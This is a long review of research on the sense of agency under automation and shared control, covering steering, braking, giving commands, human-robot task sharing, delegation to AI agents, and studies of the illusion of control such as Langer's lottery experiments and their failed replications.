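Participants' ratings of how much control they felt rose with moderate help, levelled off and eventually fell below those for manual control. Their ratings of their own performance kept rising, and were higher with full automation than with manual control in both experiments. At 80 per cent automation and above, individual participants tended, if anything, to feel less in control at the levels where they thought they had performed better.

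Ueda and colleagues put the turning point beyond 90 per cent, where ratings fell below those for manual control, but ratings had started to decline before 80 per cent. Only the 33 per cent level produced ratings clearly above manual control, though small differences at the other levels could easily have gone undetected with groups of 30. The results of the two experiments also cannot be combined into a single curve. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) note in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice several conditions tend to spread their ratings across them. Only the first group had experienced a computer that made their errors worse, which may have made moderate help seem better by comparison.

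Even with these doubts, 90 per cent automation reduced participants' control over the cursor by nine tenths without a detectable drop in their ratings. Their own steering also got worse as automation increased, with the joystick straying further from the target, presumably because the screen hid more of each error. If the automation had suddenly failed, the cursor would have jumped to wherever the joystick was pointing, and participants would not have felt beforehand that they were losing control.

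Ueda and colleagues suggest that people credit themselves with moving the cursor while it stays reasonably close to what they expect from the joystick, and that at 95 per cent automation the mismatch becomes too obvious. In a later analysis of the second experiment, they found lower ratings where the gap between joystick and cursor was larger. But the gap grew with automation, so anything else that changed with automation could have produced the same correlation.

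They also suggest that continuous operation helps maintain the sense of agency. This is plausible, since someone who keeps moving also keeps producing motor predictions, many of which will roughly match what the cursor does. But participants had to keep moving at every level of automation, so the experiment cannot show what movement contributed. Movement did not prevent the drop at full automation.

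### Pressing a key when the machine may act alone

Participants in these steering experiments did not know what the computer was doing. In *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, Nakashima and Kumada (2020) told 27 people that a moving circle would sometimes stop regardless of when they pressed the brake key. This happened on three-quarters of the trials, but participants did not know which ones. After each trial, they rated from 1 to 100 how much they felt they had stopped the circle themselves.

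Participants felt more in control on automatic trials, and less in control on manual trials, when the task included either of two features of ordinary braking, a target to stop in or a gradual slowing of the circle before it stopped. When both features were present, the ratings for the two kinds of trial no longer differed significantly. The design that made people feel most in control on automatic trials therefore also made it hardest for them to tell when they were in control.

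Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, used the target and the gradual stop with 24 new participants. On a scale from 0 to 10, average ratings ranged from 5.5 to 6.1 on automatic trials and from 6.8 to 6.9 on manual trials. When pressing the key made the circle flash white, ratings on automatic trials rose from 5.82 to 6.08, even though the flash had nothing to do with stopping the circle. When the circle flashed at random, ratings fell from 5.91 to 5.54.

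Some participants may have chosen a rating near the middle of the scale because they were unsure who had stopped the circle, not because they felt half in control. If so, the flash could have raised ratings by making them a little more confident that the key had worked.

### Help on the road

Evidence is mixed on whether assistance preserves drivers' feeling of control, although one might expect it to, since driving involves continuous movement towards a goal. Wen and colleagues' review of driving automation describes a simulator experiment by Yun and co-workers in which the system corrected the steering only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers reported less agency than when they drove manually, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The reviewers think drivers could easily detect the corrections.

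Members of the same group then tried assistance that would do what the driver already wanted. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) had 19 young men drive a simulator at about 60 kilometres an hour. Another car cut in 30 metres ahead and abruptly slowed to either 46.8 or 28.8 kilometres an hour. On half of the 40 trials, the assistance system began to brake 100 milliseconds later, whereas a driver needed about 700 milliseconds to reach the brake pedal. The experimenters did not tell the drivers about the system.

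Drivers rated their performance higher with assistance, and they kept a steadier speed afterwards. Their ratings of control over the car's speed did not change, and averaged above 5.1 out of 7 in every condition. The system braked whether or not drivers did, so they had much less influence over the car's speed in those first moments than on a manual trial, but they apparently thought the early braking was their own.

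The help lasted at most four seconds, and the experiment was so small that it might have missed a drop much smaller than the one with steering corrections. Toyota Research Institute funded the work, employed one of the authors, and has an interest in assistance that drivers accept, though the raw data are public.

Engineers also judge shared steering by criteria that don't measure how much control the driver feels. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* (2023) tested a system with five drivers who made double lane changes in a real vehicle. It proposes measuring how much effort the driver puts into the wheel and how smoothly the steering angle changes. A system could do well on both measures by making the driver's input almost unnecessary.

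### Why the same kind of help can have opposite effects

Help sometimes makes people feel more in control and sometimes less. This might depend on whether they notice the help, act continuously, and still decide what happens. The studies differ in several of these ways at once.

| Task | Did people notice the help? | Did they act continuously? | Did the machine's action fit their decision? | Felt control compared with manual control |
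|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a dot | One of 17 did | Yes | Yes | Higher at longer delays |
| Tracking at 33% automation | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Higher |
| Tracking at 95% or 100% | Probably | Yes | It fitted the goal, but hardly followed the joystick | Lower |
| Emergency braking | Unclear | Only briefly | Yes | No significant difference |
| Steering corrections | Probably | Yes | It overrode their steering | Lower |
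| Supervising an aircraft | Yes | No | From level 2, the system decided | Lower |

Ueda and colleagues report that Inoue and co-workers repeated the dot experiment in 2017 and told participants about the assistance. Control ratings still rose. The effect therefore doesn't depend on secrecy, which counts against the simple prediction from Wegner's theory that people should feel less control when they know of a rival cause. But knowing that a computer is helping is different from feeling it pull against one's hand. People aiming a mouse with software assistance noticed even the mildest help, and operators with a conventional virtual fixture felt very little control. By contrast, the computer in the dot experiment only left out some commands and never pushed the dot anywhere.

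The braking experiment was based on the idea that drivers still feel in control if a system's help matches what they intend to do. Wen and colleagues did not include a condition where the system braked against the driver's wishes, because they considered the harm from such a conflict well established. Their result is therefore consistent with the idea but does not test it. Comparing early braking with steering corrections does not settle the question either, because the two differ in too many other ways.

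There is better evidence that people's own decisions matter, although it comes mostly from other tasks. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) describes experiments in which people felt less agency when they had fewer options or acted under orders. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* (2017) found in three experiments with a continuous task that people also felt less agency when it was harder to select an action. Help might therefore raise felt control when it makes a decision easier and lower it when it removes the decision. A remotely operated construction machine described in Wen and colleagues' driving review fits this pattern. Operators felt about as much control as under manual operation when the system blended an ideal path with their own, but much less when it assisted them towards a goal. Wen and colleagues attribute the loss to poor immediate feedback, so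 this case does not isolate the effect of the decision either.

The role of continuous action in felt control is still conjecture. People felt little control with steering corrections and full tracking automation even though they kept moving, so continuous action is clearly not enough. *Time for Action* (2020) notes that agency experiments rarely use long actions and calls for more experiments that do. A direct test would give two groups the same help and the same success, and require only one group to keep moving.

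## Giving instructions to a machine and sharing a task with one

People gave orders to each other long before they delegated work to computers, and psychologists studied the human case first.

### People who command people

Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, paired people as leader and follower and gave each person one key. The leader pressed whenever they liked, and a tone followed 100 to 600 milliseconds later. The follower pressed their own key as soon as they could after hearing the tone. One of the two then estimated either the time from the leader's press to the tone or the time from the tone to the follower's press. In the first experiment, with 28 people, leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for both intervals, and each difference was about a third of a standard deviation.

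In a second experiment, which analysed data from 23 people, the follower's press produced another tone. Leaders again gave shorter estimates than followers for the follower's response (by 0.55 standard deviations), but their estimates of the interval before the final tone hardly differed (by 0.10).

Pfister and colleagues conclude that leaders had a sense of agency for the follower's action, and that neither role showed binding for the tone that action produced. But leaders and followers served as each other's baseline, so their equal estimates for the tone could also mean that both showed binding. Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the interval before the follower's response, but this may be only because followers' estimates were unusually long. In the first experiment, people underestimated every interval except when followers judged their own reaction time.

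The leaders could decide only when to press, but in *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) the person in charge made a decision with consequences. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and "victim". The agent pressed one of two keys. Both keys produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and one also gave the victim a painful electric shock, which earned the agent five cents. In one condition the agent chose freely while the commander watched. In the other the commander told the agent which key to press, and both earned the five cents. Agent and commander each estimated the time between the agent's press and the tone. The table gives the averages for the 35 women in the analysis.

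| Role | Who decided about the shock | Time estimate | Responsibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | Agent | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent under orders | Commander | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander giving orders | Commander | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander watching | Agent | 475 ms | — |

Agents' time estimates were 0.73 standard deviations longer under orders, although they pressed the same keys. The agents had to obey, so commanders had complete control over whether the victim received a shock when they gave orders, and none when they only watched. Yet the commanders' time estimates were practically the same in both cases.

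Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders may have claimed responsibility because they knew they ought to feel it. That is possible, but the commanders were also in fact responsible. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reviews these experiments and says that ordering someone to do something inevitably reduces the sense of responsibility, which goes further than the data. Commanders did not rate their responsibility significantly lower than agents who chose freely did. Their time estimates were 0.39 standard deviations longer, but this could be because agents pressed a key and commanders only spoke.

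The experiments also do not show that people are more willing to do harm through somebody else. As commanders, the women ordered slightly more shocks than they gave as free agents (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60). In a second experiment, where commanders sent their orders by pressing a key, they ordered fewer shocks than free agents gave (31.3 against 36.3).

Chains of command often include people who only pass on orders. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* reports that interval estimates did not differ between giving an order and relaying one, although feelings of responsibility did. Nobody in that experiment acted directly, so the lack of a difference could mean that agency was equally strong or equally weak in both roles.

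### A computer as the follower

In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) replaced the human follower with a computer. They released the preprint that October, but ran the first of its two online studies while Covid restrictions kept participants out of the laboratory.

In that study, participants pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. In the specific condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice named the same direction. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. On each trial, participants estimated the time from key press to beep, from beep to voice, or from voice to movement.

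Didion and colleagues analyzed data from 35 people, adjusting for the length of the real intervals. Participants underestimated the time from key press to beep and overestimated the time from voice to movement. Their error for the time from beep to voice fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from zero. It made no difference whether the instruction was specific.

The second study dropped the beep, so the voice responded directly to the key press. It also gave the movement a purpose. Participants now sent a ghost-like character left or right, where it gained or lost ten points. In the specific condition, they chose the side with an arrow key and picked the one that gained points 99 per cent of the time. In the general condition, the computer chose the side at random.

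Among the 47 people in this analysis, adjusted estimates of the time from key press to voice were 42 milliseconds too short on average, which Didion and colleagues interpret as a feeling of agency over the computer's response. Estimates of the time from voice to movement were 31 milliseconds too long, but this error did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.059), and Didion and colleagues conclude that participants felt no agency over the final outcome. Specific instructions again made no difference to the time estimates.

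The lack of binding is weak evidence that the feeling of agency was missing. A non-significant error does not prove that the error was zero, and zero on this scale does not mean zero agency. Didion and colleagues adjusted the estimates by fitting a line that predicted each error from the real length of the interval, then analysed the residuals. These average about zero across all the trials by construction, so if one interval comes out too short, another has to come out too long. The analysis can therefore show that binding was weaker for the final movement than for the voice, but not that it was absent.

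Even the difference between the two intervals, about 74 milliseconds, may have arisen because one began with the participant's own key press and the other with a word they only heard. Gutzeit and colleagues found a similar difference, 70 milliseconds, between pressing a key and merely watching. A word also takes time to say, and participants may have counted from its start or from its end. They never estimated the whole interval from their own instruction to the character's movement, although that is the interval that links the instruction to its result.

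The result for the voice is less surprising given that the "computer" was a scripted recording that repeated the participant's choice or announced a random one. It could not interpret or refuse an instruction. A voice that always follows a key press is much like the tone in an ordinary binding experiment, so participants may have treated it as the sound their key made. In the first study, binding for the voice was no longer clear when a beep came between the key press and the voice.

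### What a specific instruction changed

In the second study, participants also rated how much they had caused the character's movement, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). Ratings were mostly high when participants had chosen the direction and low when the computer had. They were low in the general condition even when the character gained points, so success alone does not explain the difference.

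Didion and colleagues describe this as a split between feeling and judgement, though the two measures can also differ for reasons unrelated to agency. The ratings are clearer evidence about actual control. In both conditions the character stayed still until the participant pressed a key, so participants had the same control over whether it moved. Only an arrow key let them choose where it went. Participants were asked whether they had caused the character to move, but they seem to have answered whether they had chosen its direction. Similarly, people who supervised the simulated aircraft gave themselves less credit for a turn when the system had chosen the heading.

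This suggests that when people give instructions to a machine, their judgement of agency depends on how much of the outcome their instructions determined. The participants' instructions determined either the only thing that mattered or nothing, so the finding does not show how the judgement changes between these extremes.

The form of the instruction may also matter. Didion and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Limerick, Moore and Coyle as evidence that voice commands can diminish the sense of agency. This would fit the long time estimates of the commanders who spoke their orders. But in the two studies with the synthetic voice, only the computer spoke, so they cannot show whether saying "left" would have felt different to participants from pressing the left arrow.

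### When the machine might act first

When a machine waits for an instruction, the person clearly has to act first. In other tasks, either the person or the machine could act, and only one of them needs to. Similarly, in an emergency on a crowded street, each bystander may fail to call for help because they think somebody else probably has. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

Le and colleagues describe how Beyer and co-workers studied this situation in the laboratory in 2017. Participants had to stop a ball before it rolled off the end of a slope and crashed. They worked either alone or with a partner who could also stop the ball. They believed the partner was another participant in the next room, but the researchers had programmed the partner's moves. Participants reported less control over the outcome when they had a partner. Beyer and co-workers think that having to consider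 what somebody else might do makes it harder for people to decide whether to act, and that this difficulty reduces their sense of agency.

In 2020, Ciardo and co-workers also found that people felt less control when they shared a task with a robot. A balloon grew on a screen towards a pin, and either the participant or the robot could stop it. Participants rated their control about 0.6 standard deviations lower with the robot than alone. A human partner had a comparable effect, but a mechanical pump did not. They take this to mean that people must see the other party as acting intentionally for the effect to occur.

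Le and colleagues tested whether the robot had to be physically present. In their online experiment, participants worked with "Bobby", a smiling face on the screen. They pressed the space bar to stop a growing circle. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it turned red before it was stopped. When Bobby could act, the program was set to stop the circle on 30 per cent of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80 per cent of its maximum size. A tone marked the stop, and the circle changed colour about a second later. Participants held down a key to reproduce the interval between the tone and the colour change, then rated their control from 1 to 100.

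The analysis covered 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second, which added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act. The table includes only trials on which participants stopped the circle themselves. A ratio below 1 means they reproduced the interval as shorter than it was.

| Condition | Control rating, first experiment | Control rating, second experiment | Reproduced ÷ real interval, first experiment | Reproduced ÷ real interval, second experiment |
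|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watching | — | 69.7 | — | 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Participants rated their control lower when Bobby could act than when they worked alone, by 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second. But binding was stronger when Bobby could act, by 0.24 and 0.28 standard deviations. The evidence for the difference in binding is much weaker than the evidence for the difference in ratings. With both experiments combined, the data were three times as likely if binding differed as if it did not, and more than a thousand times as likely if the ratings differed as if they did not.

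Le and colleagues conclude that both changes depended on Bobby being able to act. This is well supported for the ratings, which hardly fell when Bobby only watched but were clearly lower (by 0.43 standard deviations) when Bobby could step in. Binding when Bobby only watched was between its levels in the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment leaves open whether watching alone strengthens binding a little.

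### Was the lower rating a mistake?

Le and colleagues point out that participants could always press the key, with or without Bobby. But that leaves out what would have happened if they had not pressed. Alone, a participant who did nothing was certain to see the circle turn red. With Bobby, it would have stopped anyway on about 30 per cent of trials. If pressing in time always stops the circle, then:

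ΔP alone = 1 − 0 = 1

ΔP with Bobby = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

Participants who reported less control with Bobby were therefore right about the direction of the change. Their average ratings fell by about 8 per cent in the first experiment and 13 per cent in the second, less than the 30 per cent drop in contingency, although people may not use a rating scale in proportion to ΔP. Diffusion of responsibility can reflect a real difference, because a person's contribution is smaller when somebody else would have done the job.

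Contingency may not fully explain people's control ratings. If the pump in the balloon experiment stopped the balloon as often as the robot did, it reduced participants' control just as much, yet their ratings did not fall. People may discount their own contribution only when the other possible cause looks like somebody who could have chosen to act. In the first Bobby experiment, however, people who tend to attribute human qualities to machines and other non-human things did not give lower control ratings than others.

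Le and colleagues suggest that binding grew stronger because participants had the extra choice of leaving the circle to Bobby, or because they needed to tell their own actions from Bobby's. A simpler explanation is that participants paid more attention to the tone when Bobby could act, because its pitch depended on who had stopped the circle.

### Sharing a movement with a person or a computer

Bobby and the participant at most took turns, but Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, had two parties move one cursor at the same time. Two students sat on either side of a screen, each holding a motorised arm. The cursor stayed at the midpoint between their hands, and each could feel the other's pull. Together they pushed the cursor onto one of two virtual buttons, and a tone followed after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds. In other blocks,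 a student did this alone or with a computer, which picked a button at random and dragged the cursor there.

Forty-six students took part, and the analysis of time estimates included 41 of them. At the end of the session, they rated how strongly they had felt that they were pressing the button intentionally, from −3 to +3.

| Who moved the cursor | Average rating | Average time estimate (real average 500 ms) |
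|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 2.57 | 495 ms |
| Student and computer | −2.24 | 488 ms |
| Two students | 0.24 | 518 ms |

The ratings covered most of the scale, while the estimates did not differ significantly. The ratings were far closer to the student's actual control, because the computer never changed its target whatever the student did.

The average for pairs of students combines those who felt that they had pressed the button with those who felt that they had not. Relative to their own estimates when working alone, the first group showed stronger binding than the second, by 0.82 standard deviations. The recorded movements may explain the difference. In most pairs, one student regularly led and the other followed, and leaders tended to report more agency and show stronger binding. So binding did track ratings of agency when people shared the cursor with each other.

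The paper's full title adds that this is not so between humans and computers, but the experiment could not test that properly. All but two students gave a negative rating for the blocks with the computer, so there was almost nobody to compare them with. A computer that sometimes followed might have produced the same division as a human partner. Woolford and Suzuki describe a 2019 experiment by Grynszpan and co-workers in which the machine gave way when the person pushed back. Binding was weaker with that machine than with a human partner, even though participants had taken it for a human. Woolford and Suzuki think the more flexible machine's movements may have been harder to predict, whereas their own computer dragged the cursor smoothly and regularly.

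### From a key press to hours of delegated work

Someone can now give an AI agent a paragraph of instructions and return hours later to finished work. The experiments on commands and partners are the closest laboratory studies to this situation, but they still differ from it greatly. Their longest sequences lasted a few seconds, and nobody can measure binding over several hours.

The ratings carry over more easily. Suppose a user tells an agent to compare suppliers and order from the cheapest one that delivers by Friday. If judgements of responsibility depend on what the instruction specified, the user should feel responsible for the deadline and for putting price first, but less responsible for which suppliers the agent compared, although that choice may have decided who got the order. A single question about whether the user "caused" the order would mix these judgements together. No experiment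 described here used an instruction that specified some features of the outcome and left others open.

A survey by Yang and colleagues comes closer to delegation of this kind, but its 21 participants only imagined using the household robots they rated. Compared with a robot that the user steers by remote control, the model of their answers predicts the following drops in the sense of agency, on a five-point scale:

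- 0.87 for a robot that acts by itself after the user has taught it
- 2.00 for a robot that a hired operator steers from elsewhere
- 1.88 for a robot that acts by itself as its manufacturer programmed it

Participants apparently cared more about whether a stranger was involved than whether the robot acted by itself. An AI agent combines two of these cases, since the user writes the instruction and a company determines how the agent usually behaves. The survey does not show which would matter more. The taught robot's ratings may also have stayed high because its description said that users could take over with a controller if they were dissatisfied. In riskier situations, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies, participants more strongly preferred robots that left them in control.

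The experiments also left out most of what makes long delegation difficult to judge. The synthetic voice never misunderstood an instruction, and no participant could inspect half-finished work and correct it. After each trial, Bobby's partners read on the screen who had acted, whereas the user of an agent may have no record that separates their own contribution from the machine's. A user might also check the work less carefully because they believe the agent checks itself. Participants stopped the circle less often when Bobby could act (on 68 per cent of trials instead of 82 per cent in the first experiment), but Bobby sometimes acted first, so this is not clear evidence that they had relaxed.

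Didion and colleagues recommend that designers add "friction", such as a pause, to make people consider their responsibility before they give an instruction. They did not test this, and a pause would help only if people used it to make the instruction more exact or to withdraw it. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* proposes instead that machines explain their decisions to restore the operator's sense of agency. It also says illusory control may be useful if it keeps operators engaged, but acknowledges the ethical problem.

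## Whether choosing and taking part create an illusion of control

Lottery players can't influence the draw, but they still like to pick their own numbers. In the 1970s the psychologist Ellen Langer proposed that choosing and taking part can make people feel in control of events that depend entirely on luck.

### Langer's lottery

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective probability warrants. In Langer's best-known experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) reports that 27 workers chose their own ticket, and the experimenter gave each of another 26 a ticket that matched one of the choosers'. When the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back just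 before the draw, choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96.

Langer proposed that people confuse chance with skill. In a game of skill, it helps to choose your own equipment, be familiar with the task, have a weak opponent and be actively involved. When a game of chance has the same features, people respond as if skill mattered too. In one of her experiments, people cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous, although the opponent's manner could not affect who drew the higher card.

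Another experiment varied how involved people were in a lottery. Some received the three numbers of their ticket over several days and others received them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange the ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of the people who had received their numbers gradually, 64 per cent kept their original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

Langer's definition is about the chance of winning, which is not quite the same as control. Someone who thinks fate has chosen their ticket overestimates their chances without thinking they can influence the draw.

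### Other reasons to keep a ticket

A high asking price is also weak evidence that the owner expects to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that choosers may have picked a football player they liked. Matching the tickets does not rule this out, because the people in the other group received somebody else's favourite. Choosers may also have imagined how they would feel if they sold a ticket they had picked and it won. Either could raise the price even if choosers knew that every ticket had the same chance of winning.

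Anticipated regret might explain why people kept their tickets in the involvement experiment too. But those who received their numbers gradually were also more confident that their ticket would win, which neither liking nor regret easily explains.

Researchers had trouble reproducing the effect of choice long before 2021. Clark and Wohl mention that Ladouceur's team in Quebec had difficulty reproducing it with coins and dice. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 paper in which Kühberger and colleagues reported four failed attempts. *Click'n'Roll* (2015), by the economists Filippin and Crosetto, notes that psychologists regularly find an illusion of control while economists find little or none. However, Wohl and Enzle found in *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) that people who had a choice in a game of chance thought they were luckier and more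 likely to win.

### Seventeen experiments on choice

Klusowski, Small and Simmons expected the effect to be robust. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and registered each experiment's design and analysis in advance. In the first, people either chose three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. On a nine-point scale, people who chose their numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49, and those who received them rated it at 5.45. It made no difference whether people chose before or after the draw. In the third experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on a single number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average.

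Choice made no clear difference in any of the first nine experiments. In one laboratory experiment, people received one of four identical-looking chocolates that they thought might have different flavours. Those who chose their chocolate did not expect to enjoy it more, or actually enjoy it more, than those who did not choose. Another 152 people could decide whether to choose for themselves, and 69 per cent preferred to receive a chocolate at random.

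To check that their questions could detect an effect of choice, Klusowski et al. included a condition in their tenth experiment in which choosing could improve the chance of winning. Choosers bet more than non-choosers only in that condition. When the six numbers' chances of winning ranged from 10 to 60 per cent and participants knew which number had which chance, choosers bet 25 cents on average and non-choosers 20. When all six numbers had a 35 per cent chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

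An effect did appear when people estimated the probability that a particular box contained a one-dollar prize:

| Number of boxes | Actual chance | Choosers' estimate for their own box | Estimate by people with an assigned box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50.9% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 35.6% | 32.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| 3, with a reminder that the chances were equal | 33.3% | 35.7% | 33.7% |

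The differences were statistically significant but small, and most participants said every box had the same chance of winning. In the experiment with the reminder, other participants only had to say whether their box was more likely, equally likely or less likely to win than the rest. Among them, those who chose their box were no more optimistic than those who were assigned one.

### Choosing what one already believes in

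Klusowski et al. suspected that choosing had not changed anybody's mind. Suppose 20 people in 100 believe from the start that the middle one of three boxes has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the outer boxes 20 per cent each. The other 80 correctly give each box a third. If everyone can choose, the 20 believers take the middle box. The average estimate for one's own box is then:

choosers: 0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 60 = 38.7 per cent

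If the computer assigns the boxes, believers get the middle one a third of the time, so their estimates for their own box average (60 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 33.3 per cent, the same as everyone else's. Choosers are 5.4 points more optimistic on average, even though choosing has not changed anyone's beliefs. The difference comes from selection, because people who choose can take the box they already favoured.

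To distinguish selection from a real effect of choosing, one can look at the estimate each person gives for whichever box they think most likely to win. Under selection, this should be the same before and after a choice (38.7 per cent in the example). If choosing creates an illusion, it should rise afterwards. The last two experiments, with about 600 people each, tested this with three boxes. Each person gave estimates at only one point:

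| When people gave their estimates | Highest estimate, experiment 16 | Highest estimate, experiment 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone had a box | 39.9% | 38.0% |
| After choosing a box | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| After receiving an assigned box | 39.7% | 40.6% |

The estimates were lowest after choosing. The confidence intervals leave room for a rise of at most 0.14 standard deviations.

This is good evidence that choosing did not create the belief, but it is less conclusive about what caused the differences in the earlier box experiments. In the last two experiments, choosers' estimates for their own box were only 1.0 and 0.4 points higher than those of people with an assigned box. Neither difference was significant, so there was hardly any effect to explain. An unplanned analysis of the earlier box experiments does favour selection as the explanation, since choosers' highest estimates were never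 significantly above those of people with an assigned box.

Clark and Wohl ask whether Klusowski et al. are attacking a straw man. Lottery players pick birthdays because those numbers already mean something to them, so in real lotteries, too, people choose based on a belief they already hold. Clark and Wohl still think choosing can amplify such a belief. The box experiments should have detected this effect and did not, but an unmarked box means much less to people than a daughter's birthday. Choosing might have a larger effect when the options matter to the person.

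### Uneven beliefs and superstition

In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the three-box experiment with 3,064 people in the United States. They counted a person's beliefs as uneven if any of the three estimates fell outside 33 to 34 per cent. Beliefs were uneven for 22.0 per cent of people who chose a box, 22.2 per cent of those assigned one and 20.7 per cent of those who answered before selection. The data were 50 times as likely under the hypothesis that the first two groups did not differ as under the hypothesis that they did.

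By their count, 19 per cent of choosers in the original experiment held uneven beliefs, compared with 36 per cent of people with an assigned box. The larger sample suggests that this gap was mostly due to chance. However, counting uneven beliefs would miss cases where choosing strengthened a belief that was already uneven.

Monson and colleagues also asked about passive superstition, the belief that forces such as fate or the stars determine events without any action by the person. Each extra point on their scale was associated with about 9 per cent higher odds of uneven beliefs. Having gambled in the past year was not by itself associated with uneven beliefs, but compared with non-gamblers, people with signs of a serious gambling problem had higher odds and recreational gamblers had lower odds.

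In an exploratory analysis, people who were more superstitious gave higher estimates for their own box even when the computer had assigned it. Selection cannot explain this, because an assigned box would be a person's favourite only by chance. Perhaps they thought fate had intended the box for them, in which case they overestimated their chances without an illusion of control.

### Why people also underestimate their control

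In experiments with lotteries and dice, people have no control, so they can only judge it correctly or overestimate it. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore also studied situations in which people had a lot of control. They report that, across three studies, people in these situations underestimated their control. They propose that people simply make imperfect estimates of how much control they have.

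One way to see how this can happen is to suppose that people start from a guess somewhere in the middle and do not fully trust what they observe:

estimated control = w × c + (1 − w) × m

Here *c* is the person's actual control, *m* is the guess they would make with no evidence, and *w* is the weight they give to the evidence. The error is (1 − w) × (m − c), which is positive when control is below the starting guess and negative when it is above. With a starting guess of 50 per cent and a weight of 0.7, the estimates are:

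| Actual control | Estimated control | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | +15 |
| 15% | 25.5% | +10.5 |
| 85% | 74.5% | −10.5 |
| 100% | 85% | −15 |

The same rule produced the errors in both the first and last rows, but a researcher who tested only the first row would conclude that people have an illusion of control, and one who tested only the last would conclude the opposite. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* uses a similar idea, that people have imperfect information, to reconcile findings of overconfidence and underconfidence.

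The actual results were less symmetrical. Collins (2016), in another post, *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes an experiment by Gino and colleagues in which people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. They overestimated their control when clicks worked 0 or 15 per cent of the time, underestimated it at 85 per cent, and were accurate at 100 per cent. Perhaps people give the evidence full weight when a click always works because there is no doubt about it. But a click that never works should be almost as clear, unless the screen sometimes changes colour by itself, so some of the overestimation at 0 per cent may need another explanation.

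In 2023, after an investigation, Harvard University placed Gino on leave and requested the retraction of four articles because of concerns about data tampering. She has denied wrongdoing and sued the university, according to Many Co-Authors, a website that six of her co-authors set up to document who handled the data in their joint work. On the site's page about the 2011 paper, Moore states that Gino handled all the data files and that he never had the raw data. He also reports that a direct replication of the second study largely reproduced the original results. That makes the finding more credible, but the other two studies need to be replicated before anyone can rely on their exact figures.

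### Buttons that do nothing

A ticket-holder can know that all tickets have the same chance, but someone who presses a disconnected button usually doesn't know that it is disconnected. For example, CBS News reports in *'Door Close' Buttons On Most Elevators Don't Actually Work* that the head of an American lift industry body said working door-close buttons had disappeared after a 1990 disability law. Doors now have to stay open long enough for people on crutches.

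People who trust such buttons are mistaken, but they could make this mistake without confusing chance with skill, because most buttons work as labeled. Pressing a button is also weak evidence that someone believes it works, since pressing takes almost no effort. Langer told CNN that doing something gives people a sense of control and that this feels good, which might be reason enough to press.

Clark and Wohl describe a study of people with panic disorder, in whom air rich in carbon dioxide can bring on panic. Patients felt less anxious and had fewer symptoms when they had a dial that they were told could reduce the gas, although the dial did not work. They had good reason to believe they had control because the researchers had told them so. The study therefore shows that believing in control has effects, but not that people come to this belief on their own.

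Slot machines with a "stopper" button, which brakes the spinning reels, fit Langer's theory more closely. The machine determines the result before the player presses the button, yet many players feel that they caused a win. Pressing the button resembles a test of reflexes, and the reels do stop. Players who see a win right after a press may also learn to connect the two.

### Settings that do nothing

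A software setting is harder to check than a button, because users rarely know what they would have seen with a different setting. In *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) used an experimental social media feed in an interview study and an online study. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings had random effects.

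However, satisfaction ratings don't measure how much control people feel they have, and the effect may not be dependable. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, a later paper by Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, reaches the conclusion in its title. People can also fail to notice the effects of settings that do work. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) cites a study by Loecherbach in which users could adjust how varied their feed was, but their perception of its variety did not correlate with its actual variety.

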